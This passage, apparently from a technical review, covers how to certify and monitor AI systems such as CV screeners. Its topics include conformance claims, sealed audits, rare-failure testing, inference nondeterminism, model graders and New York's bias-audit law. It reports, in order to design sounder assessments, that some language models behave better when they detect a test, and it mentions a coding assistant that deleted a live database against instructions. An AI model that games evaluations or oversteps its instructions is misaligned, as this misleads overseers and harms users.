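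Several methods apply the same mathematics to systems already in use. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* presents a method that raises an alarm only when a chosen measure of harm gets worse. The stability index in ETSI's demand-forecasting example, by contrast, reacts to harmless changes in the inputs as well. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a method that tries to detect rising error when nobody supplies the correct answers.

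That method and the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) track the average risk since monitoring began, so they can be slow to react to changes. A screener that failed in 0.2% of its first 10,000 cases and 1% of cases after that would handle another 6,000 before its average failure rate reached 0.5%. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which monitors credit-risk models, uses tests that restart along the way and should detect late changes sooner.

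### When the provider wants to pass

So far nobody has tried to influence the result. John deVadoss of the InterWork Alliance in Washington drops that assumption in *Conformance as a Distribution*, published in October 2026. A conformance claim there specifies:

- the exact configuration and the mix of cases it will handle
- a maximum failure rate
- one permitted error level for certification and another for monitoring
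- an expiry, counted in cases handled
- a fallback, such as human review, and the permitted rules for when the system may act

The provider must replace the system with the fallback after an alarm, a change of configuration or expiry. deVadoss derives five propositions about such claims and illustrates each with a simulation that involves no real AI system. Most of the simulations use a 5% limit, 97.5% confidence and 400 audited cases, of which up to 11 may fail.

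#### Honest declarations and sealed audits

A provider can make its system look better by declaring that it will handle mostly easy cases. deVadoss would compare the declaration with actual traffic and charge a penalty that is lowest, on average, for declaring the true mix. A provider still gains more from a very small lie than it loses to the penalty, so no finite penalty makes every provider completely honest, but larger penalties limit how much failure a provider can hide by lying.

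In 421 of 500 simulated settings, the true failure rate was above the limit. Providers in those settings obtained a certificate 45.7% of the time without a penalty, and 0.2% of the time when the penalty's weight was ten times the value of the certificate. The general guarantee that deVadoss proves is much weaker. With the simulation's figures and the same penalty, it allows almost five percentage points of hidden failure, as much as the limit.

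A system might also behave better when it detects a test, as some language models do in experiments. deVadoss proposes a sealed audit to prevent this. Before any cases arrive, the auditor randomly selects which real cases to examine and commits to the selection cryptographically without revealing it. Independent judges assess those cases afterwards. The system cannot detect which cases were selected, so it cannot treat them differently.

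One system in the simulation fails in 6% of real cases but 60% less often when it recognises a test. It obtains a certificate 74.3% of the time if it recognises every test, 8.7% of the time if it recognises half of them, and 0.2% of the time under a sealed audit. The audited cases can also be used to score the evaluator who certified the system, by comparing the evaluator's predicted failure rate with the outcomes.

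#### Error budgets for repeated applications

A provider whose certificate lapses can apply again, and each application is another chance of a false pass. deVadoss compares three rules for setting the permitted chance of a false pass. "Halving" cuts it in half at every attempt. "Fixed reset" allows 5% each time. "Alpha-investing" keeps a running balance of permitted error, subtracting some for each test and adding some back for each certificate. The simulation covers 24 applications in a row. In each one, there is a 30% chance that the system is unacceptable, with a failure rate exactly at the limit.

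| Rule | Runs with at least one false certificate | False certificates as an approximate share of all certificates | Acceptable systems certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1.0% | 0.3% | 21.1% |
| Fixed reset | 23.1% | 1.6% | 93.8% |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 2.7% | 92.1% |

With halving, even a good system soon has almost no chance of passing. deVadoss prefers alpha-investing to fixed reset because it guarantees that false certificates stay at about 5% of the total or less. In this simulation, though, fixed reset did better in every column. The guarantee would matter more for a provider that submitted mostly bad systems, which the simulation doesn't cover. A regulator could also set one error budget for a whole company and let it divide the budget among its products, so that splitting a product in two would not give the company a second budget.

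#### Subgroups and the cost of the fallback

In the subgroup simulation, the system fails for 15% of a group that makes up 1% of cases, and for 2% of everyone else. An audit of 400 cases certifies the system 84.9% of the time and an audit of 1,600 almost always does, so a larger audit makes false reassurance about the group more likely. To guarantee the 5% limit for the group itself, the auditor would need 312 cases from it, which would take a proportional sample of 31,200. If group membership is visible in the data, the judges would have to assess only those 312.

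The last proposition concerns switching from a failing screener to its fallback, the recruiters. They may make fewer mistakes, but their time costs money. Let the screener now fail at rate *p*₁ and the recruiters at rate *p*_f, and let *f* be the recruiters' cost per case, in units where one failure costs 1. Switching lowers the total cost only if *f* is less than *p*₁ − *p*_f. A regulator that counts only failures will favour switching whenever the recruiters fail less often.

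In the simulation, the system's failure rate jumps from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 cases, while the fallback fails in 1% of cases. The monitor detects the jump after an average of 55 cases, and switching to the fallback then cuts failures from 219.9 to 40.6 per run. Switching is still the worse choice if *f* exceeds 0.19.

A smaller jump, to 8%, is more troubling for continuous assessment. It puts the system well above the 5% limit, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 45.2% of runs during the remaining 1,000 cases.

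#### What deVadoss leaves open

Sealed audits fail if the provider controls the people who judge the cases, and deVadoss offers no statistical remedy for that. There is also no answer for systems that change the cases they receive, as a screener does when applicants learn to write for it. The simulations leave out judges' mistakes, late feedback and differences in severity, all of which matter in hiring. The penalty for false declarations also requires an outsider, such as a cloud company, that can observe the real traffic, and someone would have to supervise that outsider. deVadoss proposes a trial with a real software agent next.

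deVadoss also criticises the AI Act for not stating at what confidence a claim holds or for how long. The criticism about confidence is fair. The one about duration applies to providers' own declarations but not to notified bodies' certificates, which do expire. deVadoss would treat every change of configuration as a substantial modification. That is much stricter than the Act, and a screener retrained every quarter would need four audits a year.

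### Failures too rare to test for

The number of tests needed grows as the permitted failure rate shrinks, and for failures that kill people it can become impractically large. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

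Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The second is to have several teams write separate programs that vote on each output, which helps only if the programs rarely fail on the same input. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. Language models trained on similar data may well share faults too, so a vote among three models is weak evidence of a very low failure rate.

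Systems that handle few cases in use but run quickly in tests are an exception. If a system receives one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. CV screening is closer to this than flight control is, although someone still has to judge the outputs.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that they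 are safer, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. More common events need far less testing. The fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate is no higher, and 1.6 million miles without a crash to show the same for crashes.

Testing time depends on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but a company with that many cars on the road has usually already released its product.

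### Design evidence, simulation and staged release

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about the car from before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that developers normally have reasons to expect a car to be safe, such as simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. Suppose those reasons justify 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues make the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that belief and then add the test results. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the target of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test miles only have to roughly double the odds. That takes 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

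Applied to the 0.5% limit, the same method requires 151 clean tests if the assessor is already 90% confident that the true rate is at most 0.005%, and 1,037 if the assessor is only 10% confident. The case for running fewer tests is only as sound as that initial confidence. A language model that scores CVs has no simple safety component, such as an emergency brake, to verify. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later mailing-list post by one of the paper's authors, concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on what assessors could already claim before the car was in operation.

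Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much evidence carries over to an updated version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the update is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the strong initial belief applied only to the old design. An employer whose supplier replaces a hosted model without explanation would struggle to justify even 80% confidence that the new model is no worse.

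Simulation makes it easier to run many test cases, but its results may not match those in the real world. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) works through an invented example in which 17 of 500 road scenarios and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones end in near misses. To pass, the simulator must have a near-miss rate within two percentage points of the road rate, at 95% confidence. It fails at first, then passes after improvements, with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs. A further 50,000 runs put the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. With the two-point tolerance added, the rate on the road could be between about 0.7% and 5%. Tests on invented CVs have the same weakness, because results on real CVs may differ.

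The other supplement is to release the system in stages. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty, but that the uncertainty is a reason not to allow it. The paper recommends basing the release decision on a combination of validation, careful engineering, feedback after release and a good safety culture. Kalra and Paddock similarly favour pilot studies, and regulation that changes as evidence comes in. Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal version called "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers limit early use and rely on safe operation so far to predict safe operation over a limited period ahead.

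Early testing supports predictions about only a few future cases. An assessor who starts by considering every failure rate equally likely and then sees 598 cases without a failure can be 95% confident only that the next 31 will also be without a failure. For a CV screener, at least, this early testing need not harm anyone, because recruiters can keep reading every application and making the decisions while the provider compares their choices with the screener's.

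## Experiments on whether automated tests give repeatable, valid results

A confidence bound is only as good as the measurements behind it. Two laboratories that test the same CV screener should get nearly the same failure rate, and that rate should help predict how the screener treats real applicants. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured repeatability in detail. There is less evidence on whether test results predict performance in real use, which is harder to study.

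### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

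The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The order of the additions therefore affects the sum.

Rounding makes results vary only if the order of the additions changes. The order changes mainly because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. Batches grow when the server is busy, so an applicant's score can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the common explanation that results vary because a graphics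 processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order.

Most of these differences are far too small to change a word, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two texts can then diverge.

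### How far scores move

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. They tested each set-up with numbers in a common 16-bit format and in a more precise 32-bit format. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems.

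| Model | AIME'24, 16-bit | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two models write long chains of reasoning, so a small difference has more steps in which to grow. The 9.15 is less alarming than it looks because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. The spread is much smaller on the 500 problems of MATH500.

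Individual answers are less stable than overall accuracy. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave two larger models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load and changed nothing else. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, yet accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-70B, the final answer changed on 16 problems and accuracy was just as steady. These results are reassuring for a certificate that states a failure rate, but whether an applicant near the cut-off passes might still depend on server load at the time of the test.

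Results vary more for agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on repairing 500 real software faults. Each model ran at two temperatures and in two harnesses, the programs that pass tasks to a model and carry out its commands. Ten runs of each combination gave 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread.

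An average success rate also doesn't show how often an agent can repeat a success. If an agent solves a task in *c* of *m* runs, the estimated chance that *k* runs would all succeed is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*). An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs has an estimated 80% chance of solving the task once, but only a 22% chance (56/252) of solving it five times in a row. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the faults on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

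Other benchmarks also show stable overall scores but inconsistent results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent whose overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the agent passed the formal checks in all five runs on just 15 of 32 scenarios, failed in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on a task and later scored 0.10 on it.

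A provider that runs such a test once a night could easily mistake noise for a real change. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the provider needs about seven runs of the old version and seven of the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of runs needed depends on the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not universal, and that testers have to estimate the spread for their own system before trusting a difference of that size.

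### What repeatable output costs

Yuan and colleagues' simplest remedy is to calculate in the 32-bit format. For a reasoning model, this cut the share of MATH500 problems with diverging answers from over 90% to 2.2%, but it doubles memory use and running time.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the model's basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. Developers soon added similar modes to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) recommends SGLang's mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower. Requiring repeatable output for one request can also slow down other users' requests. In *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single such request cut the throughput of the whole batch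 by 56%.

Newer methods have much less overhead. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape fixed without changing the arithmetic. Xin and colleagues keep the fast routines but fix in advance the few settings that would otherwise depend on the batch.

| Method | Slowdown compared with normal operation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-independent version of vLLM, 2025 | 62% (42 seconds instead of 26) | Thinking Machines Lab |
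| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | 34% on average | LMSYS |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, 2026 | 67% to 930% | Xin and colleagues |
| Fixed batch shape | 5% to 7% | *BlockLock* |
| Fixed settings | 4% to 17% | Xin and colleagues |

The tests used different models and workloads, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the results show that suppliers can now make output repeatable without making it several times slower.

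However, an inference engine's "deterministic" mode does not always give identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, the way the server split up the prompt, and whether it reused earlier calculations. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations gave identical results throughout. With Gemma3-4B, all four showed mismatches in every category. The tests compared the numbers the models use to generate text, so many of these mismatches would not have changed the text itself. The paper's own engine, which comes with a formal proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons.

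Xin and colleagues' guarantee also holds only within one deployment, so an assessor who reruns a test on other hardware can't expect the same output. If a provider wants outsiders to reproduce its results exactly, it has to record the graphics processors and serving software as well as the model, prompts and settings.

### Wording and harness

A test can be repeatable and still depend on details that should not matter. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. They had another model write five paraphrases of each instruction. In separate runs, they renamed data fields and changed date formats, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well with failing tools and new formats, but rewording an instruction made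 some perform considerably worse. The newest models were only modestly better at handling reworded instructions.

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's robustness to rewording by dividing its accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the original ones, with a maximum of 1. Opposite changes can cancel out in this ratio. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, it still scores 1. For a CV screener, it would be better to count the individual decisions that change, because each one affects an applicant. Chen and Xiao found that screeners react to how identical qualifications are presented, which suggests that some decisions would change.

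The harness can matter far more than either wording or chance. Devstral-2, a coding model, fixed 63.5% of the software faults in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment in one harness and 34.9% in the other. DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% in the first harness and 34.4% in the second. Because the effect differs between models, adding or subtracting a constant number of points cannot correct for the harness. A score that a model's supplier obtained in its own harness is therefore weak evidence about a screener that a provider has built around the same model.

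The choice of hosting company can also affect test results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open models have performed differently at different hosts, which may use different prompt templates, lower numerical precision or different serving software.

### Detecting a silent update

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), of the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommend in *AI Assurance* that a fixed set of prompts be run continuously and the results compared with a baseline to catch a supplier's unannounced updates. They call this the "only reliable defence" against silent degradation, but they report no experiment measuring how much it would catch.

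Non-determinism limits what a nightly regression test can catch. Suppose a provider reruns its system on 1,000 stored CVs every night, and about 1% of the decisions differ from the baseline only because of server load. An alarm set to go off at 20 changed decisions would give a false alarm about once in 300 nights. An update that permanently altered 20 decisions would trigger it almost immediately. An update that altered five would trigger it on only about one night in twelve, though the provider would want to know about the change if all five applicants had foreign qualifications.

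The provider could reduce the noise by storing only CVs whose result never varied in repeated runs. That would also remove the borderline CVs, which an update is most likely to affect.

Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than comparing decisions, because a probability can move from 70% to 65% without changing the output. The hourly tracking of model addresses described earlier compared probabilities, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies non-determinism in probabilities for the same reason. This only works if the supplier discloses them. If the supplier offered fully repeatable output instead, a single changed answer could trigger the alarm. The provider would then know that the model, hardware or software had changed, but not yet whether the change mattered.

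### When another model does the grading

A program can easily check whether swapping two CVs changes the preferred candidate, but it can't easily check whether a written explanation to a rejected applicant is accurate, because there are many acceptable ways to word one. Providers therefore often use a language model to grade such text. This is somewhat circular, since a grader that can recognise the same meaning in different words is usually the same kind of system as the one under test.

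A grader that compares two answers may favour whichever comes second, as Roy and colleagues' models did with CVs. A tester can check for this by swapping the answers. Graders can also favour long answers, which a tester can check for by padding some answers without adding content. They can also favour answers in the style of their own model family.

Repeating the grading doesn't reveal mistakes that an AI judge makes every time. In the five *AgentLens* runs, formal checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score, so the AI judge was not the main source of noise, but it could still have made the same mistakes in every run. Rabanser and colleagues list their use of a model to judge whether agents had broken rules among the limitations of their work.

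To find out how good a grader is, the tester has to compare it with human experts on the task in question. The overall percentage of agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. If 2% of outputs are unacceptable, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 98% of the time. The tester needs the grader's catch rate, *s*, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, instead. Rearranging the earlier formula for a detector's mistakes, in which *r* is the share of outputs flagged, gives the corrected failure rate:

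*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Suppose experts have labelled 500 explanations. The grader catches 80 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags 8 of the 400 good ones, so *s* is 80% and *f* is 2%. It then flags 60 of 1,000 new explanations, or 6%. The corrected failure rate is (0.06 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 5.1%. Because *s* and *f* are estimates, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 2.6% to 7.7%.

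The correction works poorly for rare failures. If the grader flagged only 23 of the 1,000 explanations, the corrected rate would be about 0.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from zero to 2.5%. Nearly all the flags would be false alarms, and a small error in *f* would greatly change the corrected rate. An assessor should not accept this result as proof that the system meets a 0.5% limit.

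The formula also assumes that *s* and *f* are the same for new outputs as for the labelled ones, which may stop being true after a model update. A tester can avoid this assumption by having experts regrade a random sample of the new outputs. If the grader flags 12 explanations in a sample of 200 and the experts find 9 bad ones, the grader's rate is 1.5 points too high, and the tester can lower the overall rate from 6% to 4.5%. This takes expert time in every cycle. The experts will also disagree with each other, as the 15 experts in Roy and colleagues' study did over CVs, so the tester should have several of them grade the same cases.

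### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Errors in a test can distort its results. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used. Some tasks had wrong reference answers and others had ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues scored the agents on only the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, because the benchmark no longer marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

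Leaked benchmark questions can also inflate a score. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST launched an evaluation programme in July 2026 with test data that it does not release. The programme will start with large models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Agents that can browse the web may look up the test answers. Rabanser and colleagues suggest generating fresh test cases from templates, with different names, formats and faults each time. A provider could generate new CVs this way every night.

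### Do good scores predict good work?

Even a clean test with a correct answer key may measure the wrong thing. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of model releases, while their combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly, and hardly at all on the general research tasks. So a buyer can't infer from a higher accuracy score that a system will repeat its success on the same task.

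They also mention cases in which agents failed in use, including a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. Such incidents show that systems with respectable scores can fail badly, but not how closely scores and failures are related, because nobody has counted the systems with similar scores that caused no trouble. Badagi and colleagues argue that general benchmarks help a company choose a model but do not show that a product is ready. This is plausible, but they base it on professional experience rather than measurement.

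For a CV screener, a direct study would compare scores with later performance at work. It would have to include some applicants the screener had rejected, and few employers would hire them for an experiment. In a cheaper study, recruiters could assess a random sample of applications without seeing the scores. This would show whether the screener agrees with recruiters, but the recruiters may also be wrong.

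Official guidance covers running tests better than interpreting them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 with voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It states that such evaluations cannot meet every objective. A second NIST document, from February, presents statistical models that estimate how hard each question is and where the variation in scores comes from. NIST tried them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The statistical models help estimate accuracy on further questions of the same kind, but not on a different task.

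In July NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published its own guidance, which expressly excludes the interpretation of results (NAAIMES, 2026). NIST's ARIA programme tests AI in conditions closer to real use. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes how the programme combines feedback from human testers with notes from experts. This makes ARIA more informative than a benchmark but much harder to run every night.

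### Tests that need no right answer

Metamorphic testing checks how a system's output changes when the tester alters the input in a known way. This makes it possible to test a system that scores CVs, even though often nobody knows what score a CV deserves. The tester only needs to know, for example, that the score should stay the same when the date format changes.

Swapping two CVs and rewording a qualification are both metamorphic tests. Castleman and colleagues' first rule for valid screeners provides a stricter one. If one of two identical CVs gains a relevant qualification, the screener must prefer that CV. Xin and colleagues' check for batch effects works on the same principle. They sent the same request in different batches and required identical numbers, without checking whether the answer was correct.

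The tester should first measure how often the output changes when nothing else does. If a CV screener changes 2% of its decisions when rerun on the same CVs, and 5% when the CVs are reworded, only about three percentage points are due to the rewording.

Test suites also need cases in which the output should change. A screener that gave every CV a score of 50 would pass every test that requires the score to stay the same, but it would fail a test that requires a better qualification to change the score. A screener that rewards expensive universities could pass both kinds of test unless one of them changed only the university. A failed metamorphic test proves that there is a fault, but a pass rules out only the faults that the tester had in mind. Metamorphic tests are still valuable for continuous assessment because software can generate thousands of them from new CVs without waiting for an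 expert to label the CVs.

### When a fixed answer helps an assessor

Repeatable output is most useful for checking the provider's account of its own tests. If an assessor reruns 150 stored cases on the same deployment, any difference from the reported results needs an explanation other than chance. Engineers can also reproduce a reported fault and confirm that they have repaired it. When they compare two versions, every changed decision comes from the update.

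A repeatable test is misleading when the product's own output varies. Suppose a model gives "shortlist" a probability of 51% and "reject" 49%. At temperature zero in a deterministic mode, it shortlists the candidate in every test. If the employer's copy runs at a higher temperature, it rejects the same candidate about half the time. Testing at temperature zero can also understate how well a model performs in use. DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% of software faults at temperature zero and 31.4% at its recommended setting. An assessor therefore has to estimate the failure rate with the settings that customers will use, over many runs and at different levels of load.

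A provider could make the product itself repeatable. There is a good case for this in hiring, because identical applications would get the same result. Variety is worth little when deciding who gets an interview, although *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference in general. Repeatable results can still be wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency gives the highest score to an agent that fails a task every time. The answer to a borderline CV could also depend on how numbers happen to be rounded, and a trivial change of wording might reverse it, so the assessor has to vary the input to find out whether the answer is stable.

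## Studies of independent auditing and of systems that recognise tests

A well-designed test can still mislead if the people who run it would rather not find problems, or if the system behaves better under test than in use. Most field evidence about auditors comes from New York City, which has enforced a law on bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. The evidence about how systems behave under test comes from experiments, mostly from 2026, on general-purpose models.

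### Four kinds of independence

Third-party status does not settle how much of the assessment an auditor controls. An auditor of a CV screener may be independent in some of these respects and not in others:

- Choosing the tests. A provider that knows its screener favours the second CV can leave the swap test out.
- Running the tests. A provider that runs them can repeat a failed test until it passes, or test a better version than it sells.
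- Paying for the tests. An auditor who often reports faults may lose clients to one who doesn't.
- Publishing the results. A client that controls publication can put an unfavourable report in a drawer.

Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware mostly help with the second item.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's rules disqualify auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. Auditors may still be paid for the audit. According to *Auditing Work* (2024), employers must hire the auditor and post the report themselves, so they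 control both payment and publication.

The rules also specify the core calculation. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor divides the share of each group that scored above the median by the share for the highest-scoring group. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1, which looks fair. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, men are nine times as likely as women to get an interview.

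Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so even a very poor ratio would not force an employer to stop using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable ratios, but serious unfairness is easiest to miss in small groups.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to gain access to the tool, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can therefore range from a thorough investigation to a short calculation on a spreadsheet the employer supplied. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a fairly thorough audit, in which the auditor examines governance and risk assessment before calculating any ratios.

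The calculation is easy to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company, Eticas, built to do it. Their problems included unreliable data, the choice of groups to cover and the metrics themselves. An employer could run such software every night instead of once a year, but it would still report a ratio of 1 for the screener that sends 18 men and two women to interview.

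### What a missing audit means

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 of them, or 4.6%, and the required notices to applicants from 13. *Null Compliance* expressly rejects the conclusion that the other 95% broke the law.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit may not use a covered tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have published an audit that the students did not find, or be breaking the law. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, so the compliance rate is unknown. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers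 used one, but 9% if 200 did.

Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the audits they knew to be public in early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The published ratios are probably better than those of hiring tools in general, because employers with embarrassing results had a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law did not cover it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how well the city enforces the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 cases of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. These may not all be breaches, because the comptroller's staff faced the same uncertainty as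 the department about which tools the law covers. The comparison still reflects badly on the department, since both were looking for the same breaches.

The city relied mainly on complaints, and received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to report a problem, only three reached the right place. A better telephone service would not have helped much. According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), job applicants often don't know that an employer is using AI to screen them, and the department had particular trouble finding breaches when employers disclosed nothing.

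The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to most of the recommendations. One simple change to the law would make a missing audit easier to interpret. If every large employer had to state publicly whether it uses a covered tool, an employer that said yes but had no audit would be in breach, and an investigator could disprove a false no.

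### What auditors learn with more access

New York's auditors usually work from records of a tool's past decisions. Other auditors can query the system directly, and a few can examine the model, its data and the company that built it.

| Access | What an auditor of a CV screener can do | What the auditor still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit CVs, swap their order, change names and measure how often decisions change | The cause of a fault, and whether customers get the same version |
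| The model and its configuration | Read the prompt, fix the version and examine the model's reasoning | Whether the provider trained the model on the test cases |
| Training data and usage records | Look for leaked test cases, and compare the test CVs with real ones | Problems that nobody recorded |
| Staff and internal documents | Ask which tests failed during development and who can overrule the screener | Whatever the staff keep to themselves |

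Roy and colleagues used only queries to discover that models favoured the second CV, and Facchini used only queries to measure how a model's bias had changed in a year. For a narrow product with a clear task, query access to the exact version that customers use may be enough to estimate a failure rate. It is much less useful for explaining a failure or finding one that nobody suspected.

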